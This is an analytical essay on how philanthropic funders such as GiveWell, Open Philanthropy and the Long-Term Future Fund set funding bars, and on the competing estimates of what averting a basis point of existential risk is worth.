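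Logarithmic returns must end once money can remove no more risk, but that could happen long after any real funder has spent its money. If each doubling of the budget averted 100 basis points of risk, reaching that limit would take ten doublings, enough to turn $1 billion into about $1 trillion. If each doubling averted 300 basis points, a fourth doubling could not avert that much, and the first three would have raised $1 billion to only $8 billion. Logarithmic returns might therefore describe every budget that funders will ever have, or fail within a few years, depending on how much risk money can remove and how quickly.

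Funders could keep reducing the remaining risk forever, but the gains might be small. If a is 0.5 from the present budget onwards, all future spending together would avert only as much risk as spending the present budget again at today's bar.

The value of a also determines how much a funder can increase its spending before it reaches its outside option, the best use of the money elsewhere. Suppose that option is a hundredth as cost-effective as the funder's current bar. The funder reaches it after a tenfold increase in spending if a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase if a is 1, and a ten-thousandfold increase if a is 2. Even someone who agrees with Todd that the list never ends would expect the funder to stop fairly soon if a is 0.5.

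### Expected funding and surprises

For a funder that plans over decades, the budget M in these calculations is all the money it ever expects to spend, including money it doesn't yet have. Its bar therefore moves when its forecasts change. As Todd noted, this can happen when it revises its expectations about investment returns, or when the world changes in a way that creates or removes opportunities. In his 2021 post on small donors, he concluded that extra money lowers the returns to longtermist giving only if funders hadn't already expected it.

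Suppose a funder has $10 billion and is certain to receive another $10 billion in five years. If returns are logarithmic, doubling its money halves the good its last $1 million does, say from 2 units to 1. The funder should set its bar at 1 unit per $1 million now and keep it there when the second $10 billion arrives.

If the donor has only a 50% chance of going through with the gift, spending $1 million today means giving up a later $1 million that would do either 1 or 2 units of good, so the bar should be about 1.5. If the gift arrives, the bar falls to 1. If the donor backs out, the bar rises to 2, even though the funder has as much money as before.

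A reader of Open Philanthropy's November 2022 statement on FTX asked whether a funding bar should be a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its future value is always its current value. If a funder can predict that its bar will be lower next year, it is rejecting better projects now than ones it will fund later. It should fund some of those projects now, which would lower the current bar.

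If investments return 5% a year, each dollar saved pays for $1.05 of work next year, so a patient funder would let its bar fall by about 5% a year. Funders find it easier to save money than to spend money they haven't received, so an expected gift may not lower the bar fully until it arrives.

Even a large fortune supports fairly modest annual spending. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Holden Karnofsky calculated how long an endowment would last if it earned 5% a year after inflation. Spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in about 50. For a $10 billion endowment, that is $800 million or $550 million a year. Spending slightly less than 5% would never exhaust it.

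A donor's giving from year to year also may not track their wealth. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* compared Open Philanthropy's grants with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's fortune and found little correlation. This shows that a billionaire's paper gains and losses are a poor guide to what grantees will receive in the same year, though not whether Open Philanthropy's bar was right.

### GiveWell's bar from 2015 to 2026

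GiveWell has the best public record of a funding bar, because it expresses the bar as a multiple of the good done by giving the same amount in cash to very poor people. Todd reported the figures up to 2022, and GiveWell published the later ones.

| Date | Bar, as a multiple of cash |
|---|---|
| Around 2015 | About 10 |
| 2021 | 7 |
| July 2022 | 8 |
| November 2025 | 8 |
| May 2026 | 6 |

The bar was not simply flat between 2022 and 2025, since GiveWell raised it to 10 for a time.

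GiveWell's bar dropped in 2021 after a large rise in expected donations. According to Todd, GiveWell was then aiming for at least 8 times cash with most of its money, but expected to put about 20% into opportunities between 5 and 8 times. Open Philanthropy had committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations that year, up from $100 million the year before. Its programme officer Peter Favaloro told Devex, in *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*, that it was planning on something like $500 million a year. He thought GiveWell's growing number of donors had shifted its marginal cost-effectiveness by something like 20 to 30% (a fall from 10 to 7 times cash would be 30%), so it could be less picky.

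In 2022 the bar rose again. Todd attributed this partly to the market decline and partly to GiveWell finding more highly effective opportunities than expected. Berger and Favaloro had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of these opportunities that year, but it was now likely to find $600 million. If that made the whole list of opportunities 40% longer, Open Philanthropy's 2021 model implies that the bar would rise by about 13%, which is close to the rise from 7 to 8. The match is probably partly luck, since donors also had less money than they had expected.

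The following year, Open Philanthropy raised its own bar for global health. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced that it would give $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, which returned its annual support to the 2020 level. Many of GiveWell's marginal grants were close to this bar, and Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* noted that a small change in the bar could include or exclude them. In some other categories, most grants were far above or far below it, so a change in assets made less difference.

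#### The change in 2026

GiveWell's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), first told GiveWell that it would set aside $175 million for 2026, and later increased its near-term commitment to $1 billion. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, up from $418 million in 2025. It had already lowered its bar from 8 to 6.

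GiveWell estimated that the lower bar might lead to about $90 million in grants that it would not otherwise have made. If GiveWell grants $1 billion in total, projects above the old bar account for about $910 million, so lowering the bar by a quarter would add a surprisingly small 10%. In the supply formula, this corresponds to an a of about 0.33. With an a of 2.7, as Open Philanthropy assumed in 2021, the same change would have more than doubled the money GiveWell could use.

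But the new bar had applied for only part of the year, and GiveWell may not yet have searched hard for projects between 6 and 8. The $90 million is what its staff expected to fund in that time, which may be a small part of what such projects could use. Even so, the lower bar explains little of GiveWell's growth from $418 million to around $1 billion, so most of that growth has to come from finding more projects above the old bar. GiveWell had increased its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years, and counted 85 by September 2026. It was also looking for larger grants and filling gaps left by cuts in foreign aid.

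GiveWell sets its bar at a level where it expects to have enough money to fund every project it finds above the bar. In 2025, when the bar was 8 times its benchmark, GiveWell estimated that its money had achieved 16 times the benchmark on average.

#### What the multiples mean now

The word "cash" is now misleading. Before November 2025, GiveWell based its benchmark on a programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households. According to GiveWell (2026), the benchmark now represents the value of raising consumption for people who live on $2.15 a day, excluding benefits such as fewer deaths. The old and new benchmarks have about the same value, so the figures in the table are comparable. But new research has led GiveWell to rate GiveDirectly's programme at three to four times the benchmark, so a project at the current bar of 6 is only 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective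 as that programme.

Todd wrote in 2021 that donors could spend billions on cash transfers, since more than 500 million people lived in extreme poverty. If GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly holds up at that scale, GiveWell's bar could fall to 3 or 4 and then stay there through billions of dollars of further giving. The supply formula gives a smooth curve, so it doesn't account for large programmes of this kind.

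Longtermist funders have weaker fallback options. Todd suggested adding $1 billion to CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics, but guessed that such scalable projects were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best longtermist opportunities then available. If he is right, the longtermist bar could fall much further than GiveWell's before a project of that size qualified for funding.

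### Longtermist funding before FTX collapsed

No comparable figures exist for longtermist grants. In his July 2022 post, Todd guessed that the bar, in unspecified units, might have been 10 in 2015, fallen to 2, and then recovered to 3. He thought most people could ignore a twofold change, because uncertainty about the projects themselves was much larger, but that a fivefold or tenfold change could affect their decisions.

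Todd had earlier estimated that committed funds across all causes also grew fivefold between 2015 and 2021. If returns are logarithmic, a fivefold rise in money would lower the bar fivefold. But this match is weak evidence for logarithmic returns, because the money was for all causes, nobody knows how much of it funders had expected, and the list of longtermist projects must have changed in six years.

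Todd's own impression also changed. In November 2021, he wrote that the longtermist bar had come down "a little bit" compared to a few years earlier, and mentioned that funders had begun to pay for things like PhD programmes. He thought the bar might stay about the same in the coming years because people were still finding good opportunities. Eight months later, he guessed that it had fallen by a factor of five. He was measuring from different starting dates, so the two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how little anyone had measured the bar.

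### Open Philanthropy's new bar

A surprise like FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 should move a funder's bar. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in the exchange, but Karnofsky announced that it would have to raise its longtermist bar. If the FTX Foundation stopped paying its grantees, many of them would apply to Open Philanthropy, giving it more projects to choose from. In the supply formula, this is a jump in S₀. Open Philanthropy's capital had also fallen over the year, and the number of longtermists looking for funding was still growing.

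Karnofsky didn't know how much higher the bar should be. He said Open Philanthropy had no precise definition of the bar, only general guidance to staff about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. While he and his colleagues worked out new guidance, they paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. They still honoured existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent grants that looked very likely to meet the new bar.

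Some readers of the announcement disagreed about what should happen to FTX's former grantees. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend more over the following year. Another replied that a project wasn't good enough to keep just because FTX had funded it, and suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. A third proposed asking FTX's former grant-makers which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since they had already done much of the assessment.

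Open Philanthropy ranked nearly every longtermist grant it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some grants from FTX-related funders. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists. To compare any two grants, they basically asked which one they would make if they could make only one. They used rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions, and sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million.

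They then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding each tier and all those above it. To decide how much they could afford, they worked out what annual spending would use up their longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years, assuming longtermist work would receive 30 to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money. They settled on funding everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 projects would also qualify under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate.

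By dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable estimate of the share that would have passed under the new rules. He added that this didn't make the other 45% bad grants.

The percentages alone don't determine how far the bar rose. If 55% of the old spending passes the new bar, the bar rose by a factor of about 1.3 if a is 2, 1.8 if a is 1, and 3.3 if a is 0.5. Open Philanthropy didn't estimate a, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rejected grants were slightly or far below the new bar. Several grantees asked it to publish the tiers, but other readers worried that people would treat them as verdicts on whole organisations.

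Karnofsky expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many more good projects had no other source of money. The bar can therefore rise while the budget grows, as long as the number of good projects needing money grows faster.

He also explained why Open Philanthropy hadn't calculated its bar directly. In principle, it could estimate how cost-effective its last dollar would be. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced recommendations he trusted enough to follow. Open Philanthropy instead chose a spending rate that, if roughly doubled, would put it on course to exhaust its capital within about 20 years, and set the bar accordingly.

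Open Philanthropy ranked hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of possible work without a formal cost-effectiveness analysis. A longtermist funder's list can therefore be considerably longer than the one Boyd describes, which contains only formally assessed projects, but its order is less reliable.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mainly to reduce catastrophic risks, came closer to publishing its supply curve. It specialises in early-stage projects. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million in total. In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described what it would do with different amounts of money in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

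One fund manager assesses each application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh wrote. The threshold rose because donations were unusually low while applications were more numerous and better than before.

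Parikh ranked applications from the previous six months by average score and calculated the cost of funding everything above each possible threshold. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each range, and Zhang altered and combined them to make fictional but representative examples. Each row of the table shows grants the fund would add if it raised the amount in that row for six months.

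| Budget for six months | Threshold | Examples of additional grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a computer science graduate to study failures in advanced AI models ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at an AI safety organisation ($40,000); three weeks of joint work with a biosecurity group ($4,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year of research on interpreting language models ($120,000); a fellowship to help a US think tank set up an existential-risk division ($50,000); four months' support for a physics student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
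| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months of work on AI safety evaluations by a recent master's graduate ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000); sending 10 to 20 materials engineers to a conference on biological risks ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year in a new area of AI research for someone whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000); communications training for longtermist organisations ($58,000); a project management workshop ($10,000) |
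| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); a philosophy master's for a student who had written a thesis on existential risk ($12,000); travel to present a paper that the managers didn't think particularly important ($2,000) |

The descriptions get less impressive further down the table, though some of the differences are hard to see without knowing more about the applicants. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged leaving out much of this information, even though an applicant's ability and suitability for the project strongly affect the real scores. Reasonable fund managers also disagreed, and some thought that with only $100,000 the fund shouldn't make any biosecurity grants, which would rule out one example in the top row.

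#### What a score measures

We can't use these thresholds to calculate *a*. The supply formula uses the ratio between one project's cost-effectiveness and another's, and the fund's scores don't provide it. A project with a score of 2.5 might be twice as cost-effective as one with a score of 2.0, or only slightly better.

The managers also don't try to track expected cost-effectiveness precisely. Zhang and Parikh explained that they mainly want to know whether an application will reach the threshold, so they take less care over exact scores for applications clearly above or below it. That makes sense for making decisions, but it makes the order of applications far from the current threshold unreliable, and the rows for $100,000 and $10 million depend on those applications.

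Scores are also forecasts, so even a perfectly consistent set wouldn't measure how much existential risk any of the grants averted, or show whether a rejected project would have turned out better than an accepted one. The ranking also covers only people who applied. Zhang and Parikh assumed that applications would keep arriving at about the same rate and quality, even if the fund raised more money than expected. If more money would attract better applicants, the threshold wouldn't need to fall as far as it does in the table.

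#### Too few applications

The $7.5 million row uses a threshold of 2.0, which was the fund's threshold before November 2022. The fund had never spent that much in six months before then because, according to Zhang and Parikh, too few applications were above the threshold. It could fill a $7.5 million budget at that threshold only because the number and quality of applications rose in 2023.

So the fund's list was finite, as Boyd described, at least above a fixed bar. Todd would answer that the fund could have used a threshold of 1.9. The examples in the bottom row partly support him, since with $10 million the fund might have gone below any threshold it had used before. But Zhang and Parikh said it might instead look for better projects itself, or reconsider its policy of not saving money for later years. They ruled out funding anything they expected to do more harm than good, no matter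 how much money they had.

The fund's bar is more sensitive than Open Philanthropy's to a good or bad year for donations, because the fund spreads donations over several months but generally not over several years. If it receives an unexpected windfall, it solicits more applications and lowers its bar, and if donations fall, it raises the bar or refers applicants elsewhere. Zhang and Parikh's reasons for not saving longer were that the fund's managers aren't experts on when to spend longtermist money, that they can't invest it as aggressively as a large foundation can, and that donors had complained about funds that were slow to make grants. Each donor can decide whether the fund's present bar is so low that it would be better to save the money or give it to someone else.

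#### Near misses

By November 2023, new donations had given the fund's managers a clearer idea of how much they could spend, and they published ten fictionalised examples of promising projects that they had narrowly turned down for lack of money. One applicant wanted $25,000 to study how Australia could survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Another needed $10,000 for help getting a green card so that he could take an AI policy job in the US government. The largest request was $130,000 for a year of research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

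The managers thought that projects just above the bar looked much the same as these, though quality had dropped more sharply around the bar in the past. When there is no sharp drop, a little more money buys work almost as good as the work already funded. The fund also regularly offered applicants less than they asked for. Reducing a grant by 20% raises its cost-effectiveness by 25% if the applicant does the same work. This can bring the grant above the bar, but some applicants have better-paid alternatives and won't accept the smaller amount.

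A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published another nine examples, this time a mix of applications it had narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. They included $105,000 for work on screening orders of synthetic DNA, $25,000 for a legal scholar to finish a book on governing AI, and $6,000 for a software researcher to work on weekends. A reader complained that the fund hadn't said which ones it had accepted. Donors could still judge whether they wanted to fund projects like these, and the fund suggested that extra donations would pay for work of similar or slightly lower quality.

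## What funders will pay to avert a basis point of existential risk

The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy ranked their grants without putting a price on a basis point of existential risk. Other people have proposed thresholds ranging from about $5 million to hundreds of billions of dollars per basis point. Much of this spread arises because they were answering different questions.

### Three questions about price

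Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, separated three questions that he thought people had been mixing up. He wrote the piece for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before publishing it on the forum in July 2026.

- **What is averting the risk worth?** To answer this, multiply the number of lives at stake by the value of a life. Sempere suggested $50,000 to $100,000 for each year of life, or more.
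- **What price would match global health?** Here the multiplier is about $5,000, roughly the lowest price at which a donor can save a life today.
- **What is the cheapest reduction the budget can buy?** This depends on which existential-risk projects exist and how much money there is to spend on them.

Averting a basis point of existential risk can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to a country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. Averting a basis point is worth a hundredth as much, or $1,000 per person, which comes to about $330 billion for a country of 330 million people. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, a country could justify spending at least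 1% of its national income each year on reducing AI risk, even if it placed no value on future generations. But a foundation with $10 billion can't pay $330 billion, and it would waste money by paying even $5 billion if it could get the same reduction for $100 million.

Sempere illustrated this with headphones, which he had once estimated were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him because they helped his mental health and productivity so much. He would pay $6,000 if he had no alternative, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so he should refuse to pay $6,000 for a pair. He thought donors deciding between global health and existential risk need to know the price at which reducing existential risk would be as cost-effective as global health work, while donors choosing among existential-risk projects should ask what their budget can buy. He suspected that confusing these two questions had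 inflated valuations of longtermist projects.

A large funder will use up the cheapest projects, so the most it will pay to avert a basis point of risk will be higher than the lowest price on offer, though it may still be far below what the reduction in risk is worth.

### Zhang's question

In November 2021, Linch Zhang, who later helped explain the Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds, asked readers of the forum how much the effective altruism movement should pay to reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. He told them to assume that the money came from a funder like Open Philanthropy that was not very short of available cash.

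Zhang wanted a price because it would help researchers decide which risks to study. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk entirely would be worth only $1 million, so researchers could stop looking at asteroid projects that cost much more. Ord's estimate for climate change was one in a thousand, or ten basis points, which would be worth $1 billion at the same price.

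Zhang called his own answer "very fragile". He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point, provided that more research was unlikely to change the estimate of the risk averted much. At $300 million he leaned towards funding urgent projects, but wanted more research before funding others. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against funding projects, though he would still pay for research and early-stage work, partly because the movement might have more money later and could then accept higher costs. Far above $10 billion he was against funding projects and leaned against even researching them in depth.

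When a reader asked where these numbers came from, Zhang said he knew of at least one project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting in the past few years, without any important new evidence about it. He had worked back from that project to the $100 million figure. He went higher in his other figures because he might be too optimistic about the project and because he expected longtermist funders to have more money in future. He declined to name the project, so nobody else could check his reasoning. He added that a friend had divided all the movement's money by the remaining existential risk, adjusted for marginal projects being worse than average ones, and got similar but slightly smaller numbers.

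In September 2022, Zhang added a warning to his answer that the estimates were off the cuff, that there were good arguments for higher or lower figures, and that he worried about other people basing large decisions on them. By then he saw more reasons to think averting existential risk was more expensive than he had said. But he also thought overspending on marginal projects did more damage than underspending, which was a reason for funders to keep their thresholds strict.

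### Other answers

Simon Skade estimated how likely an existential catastrophe would be over the next century if the movement, which he took to have $50 billion, lost some of its money. He guessed 10% if it lost nothing, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion, and 17% if it lost everything. On these guesses, the last $2 billion averts 13 basis points at a cost of about $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion averts 700 at about $71 million each. Skade used the $154 million figure, which is the right one for a funding bar because a bar depends on what the last dollars achieve.

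Zach Stein-Perlman first valued averting a basis point of existential risk at $50 million of well-directed money, then noticed that he had picked a sum he felt sure would be enough to do so. He considered the reverse trade and decided he would not take $100 million away from longtermist organisations in exchange for one basis point. He therefore lowered his figure to $25 million of well-directed money, or $50 million of longtermist funding as donors actually spend it.

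Oliver Habryka gave the answer of about $1 billion, which he called a "very rough gut estimate". He thought the projects then being funded were definitely more cost-effective than that, but saw little hope of expanding them drastically without making them worse. Cotton-Barratt's figure of 100 nanodooms per $1 million works out to the same price.

William Kiely made an estimate using a method he openly called wrong. It can be no more reliable than its starting point, Todd's guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants in global health, where $4,250 would save a child's life. A basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 lives in a population of 8 billion. Saving that many through global health would cost $3.4 billion, so the fund should be able to avert a basis point for $34 million to $340 million.

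Some answers estimated the price at which reducing existential risk would be as cost-effective as global health spending. A commenter posting as Khorton multiplied 700,000 lives by $5,000 per life and got $3.5 billion. In 2021, Sempere also counted future people, at a 5% annual discount rate, and got $70 billion. With a discount rate of 0.01% and a value of $10,000 per person, his formula gave $100 trillion. He soon added that such figures were upper bounds with no practical effect, because a funder could probably buy the same reduction far more cheaply.

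### Sempere's models

In his work for SoGive, Sempere ruled out randomised trials because nobody can observe the world both with and without a project. He proposed two limits that would let funders quickly accept or reject projects at the extremes, and a benchmark for those in between.

#### Total funds divided by total risk

For the lower limit, Sempere reasoned that spending all the money available for reducing existential risk would be good if it eliminated the risk. The existential-risk community should therefore be willing to pay, per basis point, at least its total funds divided by the total risk in basis points.

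This makes sense as a minimum. Let M be the money and R the number of basis points of risk. Spending all the money can't avert more than R basis points, so the average price per basis point is at least M/R. A funder that buys the cheapest reductions first pays at least the average price for the last one, so the price at its bar is also at least M/R. Any project that averts risk for less than M/R per basis point is therefore above the bar.

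Sempere estimated the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, over roughly the next century. For instance, dividing $6.7 billion by 1,450 basis points gives about $4.6 million per basis point. When he combined the full ranges, he got a mean of $5.4 million, with most values between $1.5 million and $13.2 million.

The threshold changes with the community's wealth. If we use Todd's 2021 total of $46.1 billion, which was for all causes, and Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century, the threshold is about $28 million per basis point. Sempere also noted that, with enough capital, the community would want to eliminate the risk and keep the remaining money, and the threshold would then no longer be valid. That would be an overhang in the absolute sense, which Todd said could never happen.

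#### A civilisation-wide effort

For the upper limit, Sempere imagined a Manhattan-style project that employed 10 to 100 million people, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, for 5 to 50 years, and cut existential risk from 100% to zero. Values in the middle of these ranges, about 32 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years, give a total cost of roughly $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. His range was $400 million to $23 billion per basis point.

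The $3 billion is a median, and the $5.4 million is a mean. The limits are $4.2 million and $3.2 billion if we use medians for both, or $5.4 million and $6.6 billion if we use means.

Sempere acknowledged that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly apply to a small group of donors, who may coordinate better or care more about the future. He kept the limit anyway because a project with a worse price couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity paid to expand it, which he took as a sign of gross inefficiency. But the limit assumes a starting risk of 100%. If the same $32 trillion effort removed a risk of 20%, it would avert 2,000 basis points at about $16 billion each, and a project at $10 billion per basis point would fall within the limit.

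#### The record of AI safety researchers

Sempere wanted a benchmark between these limits that donors could fund, like the cash transfers GiveWell once used. He considered the Long-Term Future Fund but rejected it, partly because its returns diminish so steeply that the benchmark would keep moving, and partly because its managers spend only about an hour on each grant. He chose technical AI safety research instead, and estimated its price from what the whole field had cost and achieved.

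Sempere guessed that the field had 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, who had worked in it for 3 to 7 years. He guessed that together they had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. For example, if 2,000 people cost $100,000 a year each for five years, the total would be $1 billion, which is $25 million per basis point if they averted 40 basis points and $1 billion if they averted only one. Sempere's range was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. The median is much more useful here than the mean, which was $94 billion because the price is enormous in the few combinations where the field achieved almost nothing.

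SoGive added a note doubting all four inputs. It suspected that the field had averted more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers so far, all of which would lower the price. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise the price.

More seriously, the field may have increased the risk. Sempere noted that people from the rationality community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety, had been involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that publicity about dangerous AI may attract people who want to build it. His model includes only the benefits. It also gives an average for past work, while a donor needs to know what the next researcher will achieve. He thought MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, was probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average.

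Sempere recommended that funders support projects enthusiastically if they cost less than the lower limit, support them if they are more cost-effective than AI safety research, and reject them if they cost more than the upper limit. The upper limit is nearly 600 times the lower one, and most of the 2021 answers lie between them, so funders would have to decide most cases by comparing projects with AI safety research. A project that cost $100 million per basis point would pass Zhang's test but would be more expensive than the median for AI safety research.

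### Collected thresholds

SoGive had earlier tried to set its own threshold, starting from the £5,000 it was willing to pay to save a life in global health. Its lead researcher, Spencer Ericson, calculated that this standard would justify paying £4 billion per basis point if only people alive today counted, and £2.5 × 10^55 if the future was as large as anyone had suggested. He estimated all the money in the world at no more than £10^14. Nearly every project would pass such a threshold, so it wouldn't help donors choose. SoGive therefore collected other people's answers and tentatively adopted their median, $1 billion (£750 million) per basis point.

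One reader asked why SoGive needed a threshold when it could fund the most cost-effective projects until the money ran out. Ericson replied that donors could use a threshold to decide when to save their money for something better.

Vasco Grilo, a researcher who often writes on the forum, made a similar collection. Its median is a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar (Grilo 2024, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*). A basis point is 10^-4, so at that median, averting one costs 10^-4 divided by 2.17 × 10^-13, or about $461 million.

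The table lists these figures from lowest to highest, using a central figure where there is one. It also includes the $20 billion that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned when comparing longtermist spending with global health spending.

| Source | Price of a basis point | Method | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lower limit | $5.4 million | Total funds divided by total risk | What the budget can buy, at the very least |
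| Sempere, AI safety | $27 million ($1.8 million to $1.25 billion) | Cost of the field divided by risk averted | What the budget can buy |
| Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | Whether he would give up the money for a basis point | What the budget can buy |
| Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | Todd's guess about the Long-Term Future Fund | What grants achieve, if Todd is right |
| Skade | $154 million | Guessed risk if the movement lost $2 billion | What the budget can buy |
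| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Working back from one unnamed project | What the budget can buy |
| Grilo's collection | $461 million | Median of other people's thresholds | Mixed |
| Habryka | $1 billion | Intuition | What the budget can buy |
| Cotton-Barratt | $1 billion | Rough judgement | What extra funding achieves |
| SoGive's collection | $1 billion | Median of other people's answers | Mixed |
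| Sempere, upper limit | $3 billion | Cost of a civilisation-wide effort | The most that humanity could spend |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 700,000 lives at $5,000 | What would match global health |
| SoGive, present people only | £4 billion (about $5.3 billion) | 800,000 lives at £5,000 | What would match global health |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's valuation of a world saved | What would match global health |
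| Sempere in 2021 | $70 billion | Present and discounted future lives at $5,000 | What would match global health |
| Jones | About $330 billion | American lives at $10 million | What averting the risk is worth |

The estimates also use different definitions of risk and different time periods. Zhang counted any catastrophe that permanently destroyed more than half of the future's potential value, whereas Sempere modeled extinction. Some people meant a basis point of risk over a century, but one of Sempere's 2021 answers was for a one-basis-point reduction every year.

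Even when a basis point is clearly defined, the number of basis points a project averts can depend on the other risks. Suppose a project removes a 1% risk. If there are no other risks, total risk falls from 1% to zero, which is 100 basis points. If the other risks already come to 99%, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, which is one basis point. The same project would cost a hundred times as much per basis point in the second case.

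### Mistaking a threshold for an estimate

A threshold is the most a funder would pay for a basis point, whether or not anyone is offering one at that price. In 2022, Eli Lifland compared several causes by the cost of saving the life of someone alive today. For existential risk in general, he used Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which Zhang had also proposed as the target for a new fund. Dividing by 800,000 lives gave $125 to $1,250 per life, well below the $4,500 he listed for global health.

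A commenter objected that Zhang had only proposed what funders should be willing to pay. If somebody proposed that GiveWell should support charities that save a life for $500, this wouldn't show that any such charity exists. Lifland had labelled the row as a funding bar, but it was in a table of estimated cost-effectiveness. The commenter also pointed out that some projects stop a catastrophe from causing extinction but don't prevent the catastrophe itself, so they wouldn't save all 8 billion people. Zhang agreed that this called for a moderate adjustment. He said his numbers came from an afternoon of relatively clear thought, and a few days of less careful work, about how much money longtermists had and how to allocate it.

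Grilo made the same substitution on a larger scale. He multiplied the median threshold from his collection by an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, and got about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. He went on to reject the argument he was setting out, because preventing extinction soon might not make an enormous future much more likely. But he didn't question using a threshold as though it measured what a dollar achieves.

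A threshold can contain some information about real projects if whoever chose it had looked at what was available. Zhang started from a real project, and Habryka compared his figure with grants that funders were already making. But readers need the estimates behind a threshold to know what those projects achieve, and neither man published any.

Errors can also arise when estimates are converted to a price per basis point. Sempere cited default figures from a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He converted this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price should be about $133 million to $333 million. He warned that the figures were an illustration and not a threshold, but anyone who reused his conversion would understate the project's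 cost by a factor of about 80.

### How copied figures create false agreement

Many of the numbers lie between $100 million and $1 billion, but they are only partly independent. Skade and Zhang used different methods, but according to Sempere, Thomas Kwa derived the prices in an unpublished document from Zhang's estimate. Lifland also used Zhang's range. SoGive adapted and expanded Grilo's list and included Zhang's answer, so its $1 billion and Grilo's $461 million come largely from the same people. Zhang had already worried in 2022 that his numbers would cause "information cascades", in which people adopt a figure because others seem to believe it.

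Another problem with SoGive's median is that it combines answers to different questions. Its list included Cotra's $20 billion and Sempere's $16 trillion, neither of which was meant as a price for choosing among existential-risk projects. Without those two, the median would drop from $1 billion to between about $200 million and $600 million, depending on how one counts Zhang's range.

### Arbitrary or uncertain?

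Todd told Boyd that the point at which a project counts as worthwhile is arbitrary. The range of prices in the table, from $5.4 million to $330 billion, is weaker support for his view than it appears, because most of the largest figures reflect estimates of what averting the risk is worth, or of what price would match global health. The central estimates from people who asked what the budget could buy range from about $25 million to $1 billion, a factor of 40.

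They all thought a funder had to base the number on facts, but they disagreed about those facts. Skade's answer depends on how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if $2 billion disappears, and Sempere's on how much AI safety researchers have achieved. Their answers also differ partly because Skade assumed a budget of $50 billion and Sempere at most $15 billion.

Setting the threshold wrong also does harm, as Culyer argued for health care. A threshold that is too strict leaves money unspent, and one that is too generous can let worse projects take funding from better ones.

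A real funder may never find out that it made such a mistake. In *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions*, a forum discussion from December 2024, one commenter argued that longtermist projects get no real empirical feedback and depend mostly on subjective judgement. The commenter quoted the Long-Term Future Fund's statement that there is no robust way to know whether success on its proxy measures will improve the long-term future. Health economists can compare spending with deaths, but people who estimate the price of a basis point have no similar data, so another decade of grants might not narrow the range of estimates much.

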